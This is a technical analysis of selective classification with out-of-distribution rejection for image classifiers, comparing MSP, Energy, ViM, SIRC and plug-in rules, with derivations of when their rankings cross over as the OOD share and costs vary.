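The last column follows from the error rate of 19.01%. Energy accepts slightly fewer iNaturalist images than MSP and 3.4 percentage points more ID images, but the classifier mislabels all of the additional ID images. Energy still looks like the better OOD detector, because MSP would need a lower threshold to accept as many ID images, and would then accept more iNaturalist images too. An OOD detection test counts the additional iNaturalist images against MSP but doesn't reward it for rejecting the mislabelled ID images.

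Xia and Bouganis found that, across all nine datasets, most of the advantage that Energy, ViM and a third detector, Gradnorm, had in OOD detection came from this effect. SIRC improved OOD detection less, but it did so by better separating OOD inputs from correct predictions. In all three architectures, its AUROC for separating ID errors from correct predictions was within 0.2 percentage points of that of the softmax score it was built on.

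Energy can still be useful for SCOD because it accepts only 5% of the colorectal tissue images, compared with 30% for MSP. Whether this gain outweighs the additional ID errors depends on how many such images the classifier receives.

### Varying the share and the cost

Xia and Bouganis tested this by pooling the OOD datasets and mixing different numbers of OOD images with the ID test set. In one series, they varied the OOD share and gave equal costs to accepting an ID error and accepting an OOD input. In the other, they kept the OOD share at half and varied the relative cost of these two errors. They measured selective risk at 95% recall and the area under the risk-recall curve.

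When OOD inputs were rare or accepting them carried a small penalty, ID errors accounted for most of the risk and MSP was the best score. As OOD inputs became more common or the penalty grew, the other scores improved relative to MSP. SIRC with entropy and the Residual improved on MSP most consistently and did worse only at the end of the range where ID errors dominated. Energy and ViM often did worse than MSP over most of the range, and in some cases over all of it.

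Suppose half of all inputs to the ResNet-50 are OOD and the threshold is at 95% recall. If accepting an OOD input costs nothing (c = 0), the acceptance rates averaged over the nine datasets imply a selective risk of 0.076 for MSP, 0.088 for SIRC and 0.106 for Energy. If only accepted OOD inputs have a cost (c = 1), the risks are 0.332, 0.256 and 0.281 respectively. MSP goes from the lowest risk to the highest, although each score accepts the same images in both calculations.

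### The crossover at equal costs

For equal costs and a fixed recall, a short derivation gives the OOD share at which two scores exchange rank. Let score A accept a fraction e_A of ID errors and o_A of OOD inputs, and let score B accept e_B and o_B. Both accept the same fraction of correct predictions, so the one that accepts fewer wrong inputs has the lower selective risk. As a fraction of all inputs, the wrong acceptances under score A are

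(1 − π)εe_A + πo_A

and the expression for B has the same form. Setting the two equal and collecting the terms gives

π/(1 − π) = ε(e_B − e_A) / (o_A − o_B)

The left side is the number of OOD inputs per ID input. On the right, the numerator is the number of additional errors B accepts per ID input, and the denominator is the number of additional OOD inputs it rejects per OOD input. A crossover exists only if B is worse on one kind of input and better on the other. If B is better on both, it is better at every ratio of OOD to ID inputs.

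For Energy and MSP on the ResNet-50, averaged over the nine OOD datasets, the formula gives

0.1901 × (0.6979 − 0.5213) / (0.4325 − 0.3532) = 0.423

In other words, switching from MSP to Energy lets in 34 more errors per 1,000 ID images and keeps out 79 more images per 1,000 OOD images. The switch breaks even at 423 OOD images for every 1,000 ID images, which is an OOD share of about 30%. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

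| Score | ID errors accepted | OOD inputs accepted | OOD share above which it beats MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.5213 | 0.4325 | – |
| Negative entropy | 0.5405 | 0.3824 | 6.8% |
| SIRC (MSP, Residual) | 0.5210 | 0.3498 | any |
| SIRC (entropy, Residual) | 0.5401 | 0.3005 | 2.6% |
| Energy | 0.6979 | 0.3532 | 30% |
| ViM | 0.7813 | 0.3814 | 49% |

SIRC with entropy and the Residual accepts fewer ID errors and fewer OOD inputs than Energy, so it beats Energy at every mix. It does slightly worse than MSP on ID data because its main score is entropy, which alone accepts almost exactly the same fraction of ID errors as this version of SIRC. The version built on MSP avoids this disadvantage but rejects fewer OOD inputs. By the same formula, it is the better version up to an OOD share of about 7%.

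The rates also give the selective risks at c = 0.5:

| OOD share, π | MSP | Energy | SIRC (entropy, Residual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.116 |
| 0.5 | 0.204 | 0.194 | 0.172 |

At an OOD share of 10%, MSP wrongly accepts 132 of 1,000 inputs, Energy 155 and SIRC 122. Energy accepts fewer OOD images than MSP (35 against 43), but it also accepts 30 more misclassified ID images.

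These figures are calculated from dataset means, so each of the nine OOD datasets counts equally. Xia and Bouganis plotted their curves from pooled images, which gives larger datasets more influence, so the crossovers can differ. The formula also applies to only one recall at a time. At 80% recall, all the acceptance rates would be different, and the crossover probably would be too.

Small errors in the rates can move a crossover a long way because its position depends on a ratio of differences. If Energy accepted two percentage points more OOD inputs, its crossover with MSP would rise from 30% to 36%, and with two points fewer it would fall to 25%. Changing the architecture moves Energy's crossover even further. On the same nine datasets, Energy overtakes MSP at about 48% for MobileNetV2 and 62% for DenseNet-121. SIRC with entropy and the Residual overtakes MSP at 10% and 3%, respectively.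 ViM never overtakes MSP on either network because it accepts more ID errors and more OOD inputs.

The best auxiliary score for SIRC also changes with the network. With entropy as the main score, the Residual works better than the feature norm on DenseNet-121. SIRC accepts 28.0% of OOD inputs there with the Residual and 32.9% with the norm. On MobileNetV2, the norm works better, with 32.2% of OOD inputs accepted, compared with 34.2% for the Residual. A developer with no OOD images would have no direct way to find out which score works better on their network.

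### Near and far OOD images

A single average over nine datasets hides large differences between them. Xia and Bouganis grouped eight of the datasets by how different their content looks from ImageNet-200. "Close" consists of Near-ImageNet-200, Caltech-45, Openimage-O and iNaturalist. "Far" consists of Textures, the two medical datasets and Noise. ImageNet-O belongs to neither group. The division is informal, but the results differ sharply between the two groups. For the ResNet-50 at 95% recall, the accepted fractions of OOD images and the resulting crossovers at equal costs are:

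| OOD images | MSP | Energy | ViM | SIRC (entropy, Residual) | Energy beats MSP above | SIRC beats MSP above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 0.597 | 0.687 | 0.803 | 0.589 | never | 31% |
| Caltech-45 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.547 | 0.368 | 45% | 5.7% |
| Openimage-O | 0.436 | 0.463 | 0.438 | 0.364 | never | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist | 0.332 | 0.317 | 0.570 | 0.285 | 69% | 7.1% |
| Average of "Close" | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.590 | 0.401 | never | 7.1% |
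| Textures | 0.366 | 0.225 | 0.076 | 0.157 | 19% | 1.7% |
| Colonoscopy | 0.265 | 0.142 | 0.446 | 0.181 | 21% | 4.1% |
| Colorectal | 0.303 | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.204 | 12% | 3.5% |
| Noise | 0.568 | 0.291 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 11% | 0.7% |
| Average of "Far" | 0.376 | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 14% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-O | 0.598 | 0.619 | 0.462 | 0.508 | never | 3.8% |

On the "Close" images, Energy accepts slightly more OOD inputs than MSP on average, as well as more ID errors, so MSP is the better choice at every OOD share. On the "Far" images, Energy accepts less than half as many OOD inputs as MSP and becomes the better choice once the OOD share passes 14%. Xia and Bouganis's pooled results agree with this. Energy and ViM always did worse than MSP on their "Close" data, and did clearly better on their "Far" data when OOD inputs were common.

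ViM is the least consistent of the four scores. It accepts 3 in 1,000 noise images, compared with more than half for MSP, but it also accepts four-fifths of the images in Near-ImageNet-200. ViM would look excellent on a benchmark with many textures and synthetic images.

SIRC does better than MSP on every dataset once OOD inputs are common enough, although on Near-ImageNet-200 they must make up 31% of the stream and the gain is tiny. But Energy accepts fewer images than SIRC from both medical datasets, and for colorectal tissue the difference is large enough that Energy overtakes SIRC when OOD inputs make up about 16% of the stream.

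The 30% crossover between Energy and MSP therefore depends partly on which datasets are included. Removing only Noise would raise it to 38%. A developer who knows that a fifth of future inputs will be OOD still doesn't know which of the two scores to use. Energy is marginally better if those inputs resemble textures, but MSP, the older softmax score, is clearly better if they resemble the known classes, which is often more plausible in deployment.

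### Newer networks

The experiment tested convolutional networks and scores from 2022. Two later studies repeat parts of the comparison with transformers, a newer type of network, but neither varies the OOD share or the cost. They therefore show which scores do well on particular mixtures, but not at what OOD share or cost the ranking of two scores changes.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, compared post-hoc scores on DeiT-B, a transformer trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They counted each accepted ID error and each accepted OOD input as one error. Their version of AURC measures coverage on ID inputs only, so its values are not comparable with those in earlier sections. The results for near and far OOD data were:

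| Score | DeiT-B, near | DeiT-B, far | ResNet-18, near | ResNet-18, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.241 | 0.098 | 0.203 | 0.368 |
| SIRC (MSP, Residual) | 0.245 | 0.103 | 0.199 | 0.355 |
| SIRC (entropy, Residual) | 0.268 | 0.119 | 0.199 | 0.350 |
| ViM | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Energy | 0.356 | 0.214 | 0.206 | 0.346 |

The last two columns are for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, and they fit the pattern from 2022. SIRC beats MSP on both kinds of OOD data, while Energy beats it only on far data. On the transformer, MSP beats all the other scores in the table on both kinds, including SIRC, and Energy does much worse.

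Li and colleagues tried another way to keep the softmax information. They accept an input only if its MSP passes one threshold and a separate OOD score passes another, instead of merging the two scores into one number. On DeiT-B with far OOD data, adding ViM as the second score lowered their AURC from 0.098 to 0.082. But the 0.082 uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, chosen on the test data, so adding a second score can hardly make the result worse.

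In a separate, more realistic experiment on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues chose thresholds using images from CIFAR-10, a similar dataset, as the OOD inputs, then tested them with handwritten digits from MNIST. They measured F1, which combines the fraction of accepted labels that are right with the fraction of ID inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. Using both thresholds gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for MSP alone and 24.9% for the OOD score alone. Choosing the thresholds on the digits themselves would have given 31.9%. Adding the second threshold therefore raised F1 by less than the change in OOD inputs lowered it.

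Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, tested a CLIP-type vision-language model, which classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. They mixed ImageNet with four sets of images from unknown classes. The average relative AURC was 0.34 for MSP, 1.03 for Energy and 1.05 for SIRC, where 1 corresponds to random rejection. Their version of SIRC used MSP and the feature norm.

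Even on ImageNet alone, SIRC had a relative AURC of 1.04, so it had lost the information about ID errors that it is supposed to retain. Heng and Soh do not explain this, but the reason may be the scale of the logits, which they compute as products of image and text vectors. If both vectors have length 1 and no rescaling follows, every logit lies between −1 and 1, and with 1,000 classes MSP cannot exceed 0.8%. The term 1 − MSP is then almost the same for every image. A change of one standard deviation in the feature norm would move the SIRC score more than the whole possible range of MSP does, so the auxiliary score would in effect determine the ranking.

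On EVA, a transformer trained with class labels, SIRC was closer to MSP but still worse, with an average relative AURC of 0.30 compared with 0.26 for MSP. Energy was again far worse, at 0.52.

EVA also provides a recent example of a reversal, although with a different OOD detector. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's feature vector lies from the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the features. On ImageNet alone, it had a worse AURC than MSP (0.040 against 0.033). With iNaturalist images added, it had a better one (0.066 against 0.085), and it also beat MSP with each of the other three OOD datasets. For each dataset, the two scores must therefore switch rank at some OOD share between zero and the share in the test.

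Heng and Soh modified the Mahalanobis score for SCOD. They calculate one set of class averages from training images that the network labels correctly and another from those it mislabels. They then score a new image by the difference between its distances to the two sets. On EVA, this score beat MSP on ImageNet alone (an AURC of 0.026 against 0.033) and on all four mixtures, so the reversal disappeared. On a ResNet-50, however, its AURC on ImageNet alone was worse than MSP's (0.130 against 0.097).

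## A fixed rejection budget and a stated cost for accepting OOD inputs

MSP, Energy and SIRC each rank inputs in the same order regardless of the OOD share and the cost of accepting an OOD input. Narasimhan and colleagues instead started from the costs and a limit on rejections, and derived the rule that minimises those costs. That rule's ranking depends on both π and c, so a score that ignores them will generally be best for some deployments and not for others.

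The rejection budget is the largest fraction of all inputs that the rule may reject. It suits an operator with limited staff, such as the bank described earlier, because a rejected OOD input takes up a reviewer's time just as a difficult ID input does. A budget of 20% means a minimum coverage of 80%. Within the budget, Narasimhan and colleagues minimise (1 − c_fn)εe + c_fn·o, where c_fn is their weight for accepted OOD inputs.

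The derivation below instead uses generalised risk, (1 − π)(1 − c)εe + πco, to keep the costs in terms of c. This ranks rules the same way after the conversion given in the first section. At a fixed coverage, generalised risk and selective risk differ only by a constant factor, so the same rule minimises both.

### The optimal rule, one input at a time

Under a fixed budget, each rejection leaves fewer for other inputs, so the decisions depend on one another. The standard solution is to replace the budget with a penalty λ for each rejection, which allows each input to be judged separately. Raising the penalty reduces the number of rejections. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that if the densities and class probabilities are continuous, some value of λ uses up the budget exactly.

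Two quantities describe an input x. The error probability r(x) is the probability that the classifier's label is wrong if x is in-distribution. The density ratio g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x) is the number of times more common x is among OOD inputs than among ID inputs. In the stream as a whole, ID inputs like x arrive in proportion to (1 − π)p_in(x) and OOD inputs like x in proportion to πp_out(x). Accepting them costs

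(1 − π)p_in(x)(1 − c)r(x) + πp_out(x)c

and rejecting them costs

λ[(1 − π)p_in(x) + πp_out(x)]

The rule should reject x when accepting costs more. Collecting the OOD terms on the left and dividing by (1 − π)(1 − c)p_in(x) gives

r(x) + [π(c − λ) / ((1 − π)(1 − c))]·g(x) > λ/(1 − c)

The left side is a weighted sum of the error probability and the density ratio, and the right side is the same threshold for every input. The classifier should still predict the most probable ID class.

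Two older rules are special cases. If π = 0, the density ratio drops out and the rule rejects when r(x) exceeds λ/(1 − c). This is Chow's rule, with the cost of a rejection measured relative to the cost of an ID error. If c = 1, ID errors cost nothing and the comparison of the two costs reduces to

g(x) > λ(1 − π) / [π(1 − λ)]

The rule then rejects by density ratio alone, which is pure OOD detection.

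Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived a similar rule with separate costs for rejecting ID and OOD inputs. If rejecting an OOD input is free, λ disappears from the weight on the density ratio, which becomes

w = πc / [(1 − π)(1 − c)]

This is the number of OOD inputs per ID input multiplied by the cost of an accepted OOD input relative to an ID error. The same w appears under other limits on rejection, including a limit on lost correct predictions, which is what a recall target sets:

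| What the limit counts | Reject first the inputs with the highest |
|---|---|
| Rejected ID inputs | r + wg |
| Rejected correct predictions | (r + wg) / (1 − r) |
| All rejected inputs | (r + wg) / (1 + πg/(1 − π)) |

The numerator is proportional to the cost that a rejection avoids, and the denominator to how much of the limited quantity it uses. None of the three expressions contains λ, so a developer who knows π and c can rank inputs once and then use the budget to set the threshold.

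### When the ranking has to change

The order in which a rule should reject inputs can depend on the OOD share, π. For example, the pet classifier might receive a blurred photograph with an error probability of 0.4 and a density ratio of 0.05, and a roadside photograph with an error probability of 0.05 and a density ratio of 0.5. With π = 0.25 and c = 0.75, w is 1. Under a budget on all rejections, the roadside photograph scores 0.47 and the blurred one 0.44, so the rule should reject the roadside photograph first. If π falls to 0.1, w falls to 1/3. The roadside photograph then scores 0.21 and the blurred one 0.41, so the rule should reject the blurred photograph first.

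The values also depend on the kind of limit. With π back at 0.25, a limit on lost correct predictions gives 0.75 for the blurred photograph and 0.58 for the roadside one. Rejecting the blurred photograph uses less of this limit because its predicted label is less likely to be correct.

One ranking can, however, be optimal at every mix if the budget counts all rejections and accepting an OOD input costs at least as much as accepting an ID error. This happens when the error probability and the density ratio never rank two inputs in opposite orders. It also happens when ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, in which case the rule should reject every OOD input first and then the ID inputs with the highest error probability. Different deployments can also share a ranking. When only rejected ID inputs count toward the budget, π = 0.25 with c = 0.75 requires the same order as π = 0.5 with c = 0.5, because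 w is 1 in both.

When the OOD cost is low, a high density ratio can favor accepting an input. With c = 0.25 and a budget tight enough that λ exceeds 0.25, the weight on the density ratio is negative. The few available rejections should then go to probable ID errors, which have three times the cost of accepted OOD inputs.

Heng and Soh express the optimal rule as a single ratio, the density of an input among correct predictions divided by its density among wrong ones, where "wrong" includes both ID errors and OOD inputs. They present this as simpler than treating the two groups separately, but the density of wrong predictions still depends on the share of OOD inputs. In this report's notation, their ratio is proportional to (1 − r)/(r + πg/(1 − π)). The ratio also treats both kinds of error as equally costly, and at c = 0.5 it gives the same order as the last two rows of the table.

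### Why SIRC's product is not optimal

When SIRC uses MSP as its main score, S_max − S₁ equals 1 − MSP, an estimate of the error probability. SIRC multiplies this estimate by a penalty factor for unfamiliar images, whereas the optimal rule adds a term for the density ratio. The difference matters most for an unfamiliar image that the classifier labels very confidently. If the estimated error probability is 0.001, the penalty factor must reach about 500 before SIRC ranks the image as low as an ordinary one with an error probability of 0.5. With the default constants, this requires an auxiliary score more than nine standard deviations below the ID average. In the sum r + wg with w = 1, a density ratio of 0.5 is enough to rank the image that low.

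Narasimhan and colleagues concluded that SIRC may be suboptimal because the optimal rule does not have SIRC's form. Franc and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2024 for SIRC with the true error probability and density ratio.

Xia and Bouganis decided against a weighted sum because it reorders ordinary ID images. This doesn't contradict the theory, which adds a density ratio rather than a raw feature score. If the ID and OOD distributions are well separated, the density ratio is close to zero for ordinary ID images and barely affects their order.

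MSP leaves out the density ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two classes whose inputs form overlapping bell curves centered on either side of zero. MSP is lowest near zero, where training inputs are common but ambiguous, and approaches 1 far from zero, where training inputs are rare. If OOD inputs are spread evenly along the line, an OOD detector should keep the middle and reject the far ends, but rejecting the inputs with the lowest MSP removes the middle first.

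### Putting estimates into the formula

The true error probability and density ratio are unknown, so Narasimhan and colleagues substitute estimates and call the result a plug-in rule. Their "black-box" versions estimate the error probability with MSP and the density ratio with either the feature norm or the Residual. SIRC uses the same scores, so comparing it with these versions mainly tests the different ways of combining them.

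A third, "loss-based" version trains the network with an extra output that separates ID images from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images, then converts this output into a density ratio. All three versions meet a budget by searching over λ, without retraining. The experiments assume that the developer knows what share of the test inputs are OOD.

A theorem in the paper bounds how much worse a plug-in rule can be than the optimal one. The bound depends on the errors in the estimated class probabilities and density ratios, so a rule with good estimates is close to optimal. The bound is of little use for the black-box versions, since neither the feature norm nor the Residual was designed to estimate a density ratio. Even a score that orders inputs perfectly can be on the wrong scale. If its values are ten times too high, the rule behaves as if w were ten times larger.

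### Results with equal numbers of ID and OOD images

In the main experiments, half of the test images are OOD, so c_fn and c are equal, and both are 0.75. The measure is AURC, which would be 0.115 even for a classifier that made no errors and ranked the images perfectly, according to the formula for a perfect selector.

The first experiments use CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-56, a small convolutional network, and average results over five training runs. The OOD images are house numbers (SVHN), scenes (Places and two versions of LSUN) and textures. For the loss-based rule, 90% of the unlabelled mixture comes from 300K Random Images, a general image collection.

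| OOD images | MSP | SIRC (Residual) | Plug-in (Residual) | Plug-in (norm) | Loss-based plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.223 | 0.289 |
| Places | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| LSUN | 0.323 | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.243 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.321 | 0.349 | 0.187 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.245 | 0.249 |

Both black-box rules beat SIRC with the same auxiliary score on all five datasets. On SVHN the gain over SIRC is large and well outside the 95% confidence intervals. The advantage of the best plug-in rule can't be statistically significant on Places, though Narasimhan and colleagues describe it as significant in every case. Outlier exposure, which trains the network on outlier images and then uses MSP, ties with the loss-based rule there at 0.305, and is slightly ahead in the table with confidence intervals, at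 0.304 against 0.306. The best plug-in rule also differs from dataset to dataset, and a developer would have to choose one of the three before seeing the results.

The loss-based rule's AURC depends heavily on the choice of outliers. With OpenImages, another general collection, in the unlabelled mixture, its AURC falls to 0.182 on Places but rises to 0.315 on SVHN, worse than MSP. When only 10% of the mixture is OOD but those images come from the same dataset as the OOD test images, the AURC is 0.199 on Places and 0.221 on SVHN. Most of the improvement on Places comes from the data, since a competing method that trains on the same mixture reaches 0.220 there, compared with 0.318 for the better black-box rule.

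One of the additional tests uses noisy copies of CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs. The loss-based rule has an AURC of 0.185, and MSP has 0.359. But the measure penalizes every accepted noisy image, even if the classifier labels it correctly, so the result is of little use to someone who would accept a correct label for a noisy photograph.

In another additional table, the norm version has an AURC of 0.210 on Places, but the main results list 0.318 for what appears to be the same test. The paper does not explain the difference. The additional table also includes ODIN, an OOD detector based on an adjusted softmax, which scores 0.217 and is missing from the main tables.

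On ImageNet, the classifier is a pre-trained ResNet-101 and none of the methods sees OOD images in training. The results are less favourable to the plug-in rules:

| OOD images | MSP | SIRC (Residual) | Plug-in (Residual) | SIRC (norm) | Plug-in (norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.222 | 0.261 |
| LSUN | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.229 | 0.257 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.248 | 0.337 |
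| Colorectal | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.220 | 0.283 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.219 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.226 | 0.270 |
| Openimage-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.222 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.313 | 0.333 |

The plug-in rule with the Residual is the best method on five of the eight datasets and worse than MSP on the other three. With the feature norm, it is worse than MSP on all eight. SIRC with the same norm never differs from MSP by more than 0.012. SIRC's form is theoretically wrong, but it limits the influence of the auxiliary score, and therefore the damage from a poor one. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that when the density ratio is inaccurate, their rules often do worse than SIRC with the same scores.

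They also tested the rules on ImageNet-200 with a ResNet-50, the setting Xia and Bouganis used. With the Residual, the plug-in rule beats SIRC on six of twelve OOD datasets by at most 0.010, ties on one and loses on five by up to 0.066. Three of those five losses are on Near-ImageNet-200, ImageNet-O and a set of other Caltech objects. On Near-ImageNet-200, whose classes resemble the known ones, the plug-in rule has an AURC of 0.247, compared with 0.204 for SIRC and 0.209 for MSP. Even the right way of combining two scores helps little when one of them doesn't distinguish the OOD images from the known classes.

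### Other OOD shares

Narasimhan and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiments with four other OOD shares, at which the objective no longer matches the reported measure. The objective applies c_fn to the acceptance rates of the two groups, while the reported AURC pools all accepted images and applies the same weight to each image. The two agree directly only when the groups are equally large. At an OOD share of 0.25, c_fn = 0.75 in the objective corresponds to c = 0.9 in the AURC, and at a share of 0.75 it corresponds to c = 0.5, but the reported AURC uses 0.75 throughout. If the plug-in rules followed the published formulas, they minimised a different cost from the one the evaluation measured, so the results may understate how well they can perform.

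The following AURCs are for SVHN. "Reject class" is a network trained on the unlabelled mixture with an additional class for outliers.

| OOD share, π | MSP | Energy | Reject class | SIRC (Residual) | Plug-in (Residual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 0.25 | 0.166 | 0.156 | 0.175 | 0.133 | 0.110 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.282 | 0.287 | 0.258 | 0.205 |
| 0.75 | 0.488 | 0.462 | 0.460 | 0.442 | 0.378 |
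| 0.99 | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.719 |

The ranking of the methods changes with the share. Energy is worse than MSP at a share of 0.01 and better at 0.25. The network with a reject class overtakes MSP between 0.25 and 0.5 and overtakes Energy between 0.5 and 0.75. On SVHN, the plug-in rule with the Residual beats the others at every share except 0.01, where it ties with SIRC. On textures, the best plug-in rule is the loss-based one at 0.25 (0.132 against 0.139 for the norm version) and the norm version at 0.5 and 0.75.

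At an OOD share of 0.99, the methods look almost equal because their AURCs can differ only slightly. With a classifier that makes no errors, a perfect selector would have an AURC of 0.708, and random rejection would have about 0.743.

Narasimhan and colleagues write that one of their plug-in methods remains the best at every share. Places at a share of 0.75 is an exception, since outlier exposure and the reject class both score 0.487 there, slightly better than the best plug-in rule's 0.489.

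### Other costs

A final series of experiments keeps half of the images OOD and sets c_fn, which here equals c, to 0.5 or 0.9. (The accompanying text states that a lower c_fn brings the task closer to OOD detection, but according to the formula, a higher one does.) Which method is better also depends on the cost. MSP beats the network with a reject class on four of the five datasets at c = 0.5, but loses to it on all five at c = 0.75.

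For a fixed ranking, AURC is linear in c, so we can calculate where two methods have equal AURC from their values at two settings of c. On SVHN, MSP's AURC rises from 0.256 at c = 0.5 to 0.307 at c = 0.75, while the reject class's falls from 0.296 to 0.287. They are equal at c ≈ 0.67, where an accepted OOD image costs twice as much as an ID error.

The plug-in rule's advantage over MSP also depends on the cost. On SVHN, the version with the Residual has a lower AURC than MSP, by 0.024 at c = 0.5 and by 0.149 at c = 0.9. On Places, this version ties with MSP at 0.271 when the costs are equal. It beats MSP on Places at c = 0.9, but outlier exposure has the lowest AURC, at 0.315, compared with 0.326 for the best plug-in rule.

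## An objective that leaves out the share of OOD inputs

The optimal rule in the previous section depends on the OOD share π, which a developer rarely knows before deployment and which can change afterwards. In 2023, Franc and colleagues compared three ways of stating the task that differ in what the user must specify.

- In the cost-based model, the user assigns a cost to every outcome, including the rejection of an ID input.
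- In the bounded TPR-FPR model, the user sets a minimum ID acceptance rate, T, and a maximum for o, the accepted fraction of OOD inputs. The best rule within both limits is the one with the lowest error rate among accepted ID inputs.
- In the bounded precision-recall model, the user sets T and a minimum precision, which is the fraction of accepted inputs that are ID.

All three models lead to a rule that rejects the inputs with the highest r + μg, where r is the error probability, g is the density ratio and μ is a number that depends on the model. The OOD share π enters the cost-based model as a factor of π/(1 − π) in μ, and the precision-recall model through the definition of precision. The TPR-FPR model does not include π, so Franc and colleagues consider it useful when π is unknown.

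However, a user still has to choose the limit on o. Suppose they want nine out of ten accepted inputs to be ID, with T = 0.7. If the rule accepts exactly 70% of ID inputs, the definition of precision gives

o ≤ 0.7 × [(1 − π)/π] × (0.1/0.9)

The limit is 0.70 at an OOD share of 10%, 0.23 at 25% and 0.08 at 50%. The user needs some idea of π to translate the requirement into a limit on o.

Franc and colleagues illustrate the models with inputs that are single numbers. Three known classes form bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3, and the OOD inputs, a quarter of the total, cluster around 3. With T = 0.7 and o limited to 0.2, ranking by density ratio alone leaves an error rate of 15.7% among accepted ID inputs. Ranking by error probability alone cannot meet both limits, because error probability is low near 3, where the OOD inputs lie. The best weighted sum of the two lowers the error rate to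 13.3%. Replacing the limit on o with a minimum precision of 0.9 lowers it further, to 12.9%, because o can then reach 0.23 when a quarter of the inputs are OOD.

In their tests on real images, they set T to 0.8 and the limit on o to the highest value that any of the compared methods reached, so it excluded none of them. This limit was too loose, and the measure in effect reflected only ID errors. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, for example, MSP had an error rate of 0.676% among accepted ID images whether the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet or a set of handwritten digits.

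### The share returns through the weight

In *SCOD*, published in 2024, Franc and colleagues replaced the limit on o with a weight. They minimise

(1 − α) × (selective risk on ID inputs) + α × o

subject to a minimum ID acceptance rate T. None of these quantities depends on π. Their main argument for this objective is that π is unknown in practice and often changes, so a rule that depends on it would need constant adjustment. They also argue that the objective has a closed-form solution, r + [αT/(1 − α)]g, whereas with a minimum coverage the developer must search for the weight on g using clean OOD data. A further advantage is that the developer can set the threshold with ID data alone. They accept that some applications may call for a minimum coverage instead.

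The last two advantages come from the limit on ID acceptance rather than from leaving π out of the objective. Minimising expected cost under the same kind of limit also has a closed-form solution, the r + wg of the previous section, and setting the threshold again requires only ID data.

The main argument is weaker because the user has to choose α. If the rule accepts a fraction T of ID inputs, its expected cost per input is

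(1 − π)(1 − c)T × (selective risk on ID inputs) + πc × o

Minimising the share-free objective minimises this cost only if the two weights are in the same proportion:

α/(1 − α) = πc / [(1 − π)(1 − c)T]

The right weight α still depends on π, even though the measure no longer does. For T = 0.95, the second column below gives the α that minimises expected cost when both kinds of error cost the same. The third column gives the relative cost that a user implicitly assigns to an accepted OOD input by keeping α at 0.5.

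| OOD share, π | Right α at equal costs | Cost of an accepted OOD input relative to an ID error, if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.311 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.95 |

A developer who keeps α = 0.5 while the OOD share falls from 50% to 1% is therefore treating each accepted OOD input as about a hundred times more costly than before. The developer may want this, but probably did not choose it deliberately.

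The blurred and roadside photographs from the previous section show the effect on individual decisions. With α = 0.5 and T = 0.95, the weight on the density ratio is 0.95, and the rule rejects the roadside photograph first whatever the share of OOD inputs. At π = 0.1 and c = 0.75, the correct weight is 1/3, so the rule keeps the blurred photograph even though accepting it has the higher expected loss.

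Comparisons between methods depend on α in the same way. At 95% recall of correct predictions, the ResNet-50 from the earlier experiment has an error rate of 11.4% among accepted ID images with MSP and 14.7% with Energy. It accepts 43.3% of OOD images with MSP and 35.3% with Energy. With α = 0.5, the objective is 0.273 for MSP and 0.250 for Energy, so Energy ranks higher. At equal costs, though, MSP was the better choice for every OOD share below 30%. Under this objective, the two scores still exchange rank, at α = 0.29.

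Franc and colleagues nearly state this dependence in one of their proofs. To convert their problem into a cost-based one, they set the OOD share to α and the cost of accepting an OOD input to T, with an ID error costing 1. An α of 0.5 thus corresponds to a cost-based problem in which half of all inputs are OOD. The optimal rule for a given α stays the same when π changes, but it may no longer have the lowest expected cost.

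An objective that leaves out the share of OOD inputs suits requirements stated as rates. For example, a certification body could require a skin-image classifier to accept no more than 5% of photographs that show no skin, however rare such photographs are. The user would then have a reason to fix o regardless of the share of OOD inputs.

### What ID data alone cannot settle

Even with a suitable α, the developer needs the density ratio, which depends on the OOD distribution. Franc and colleagues prove that an algorithm that sees only ID examples and has at least two different selection rules to choose from cannot meet the standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning for all ID and OOD distributions. This standard requires an algorithm to come, with high probability, within a chosen distance of the best possible objective and of the required ID acceptance rate. The number of training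 examples the algorithm needs may depend on the desired accuracy and probability, but not on the distributions.

Suppose the pet classifier's training set contains a few dark photographs and a few overexposed ones, and the rule may reject 5% of ID inputs. The rule should use its rejections on dark photographs if most OOD inputs are dark, and on overexposed ones if most OOD inputs are overexposed. The training set is the same in both cases, and more photographs of pets would not help to tell which case applies.

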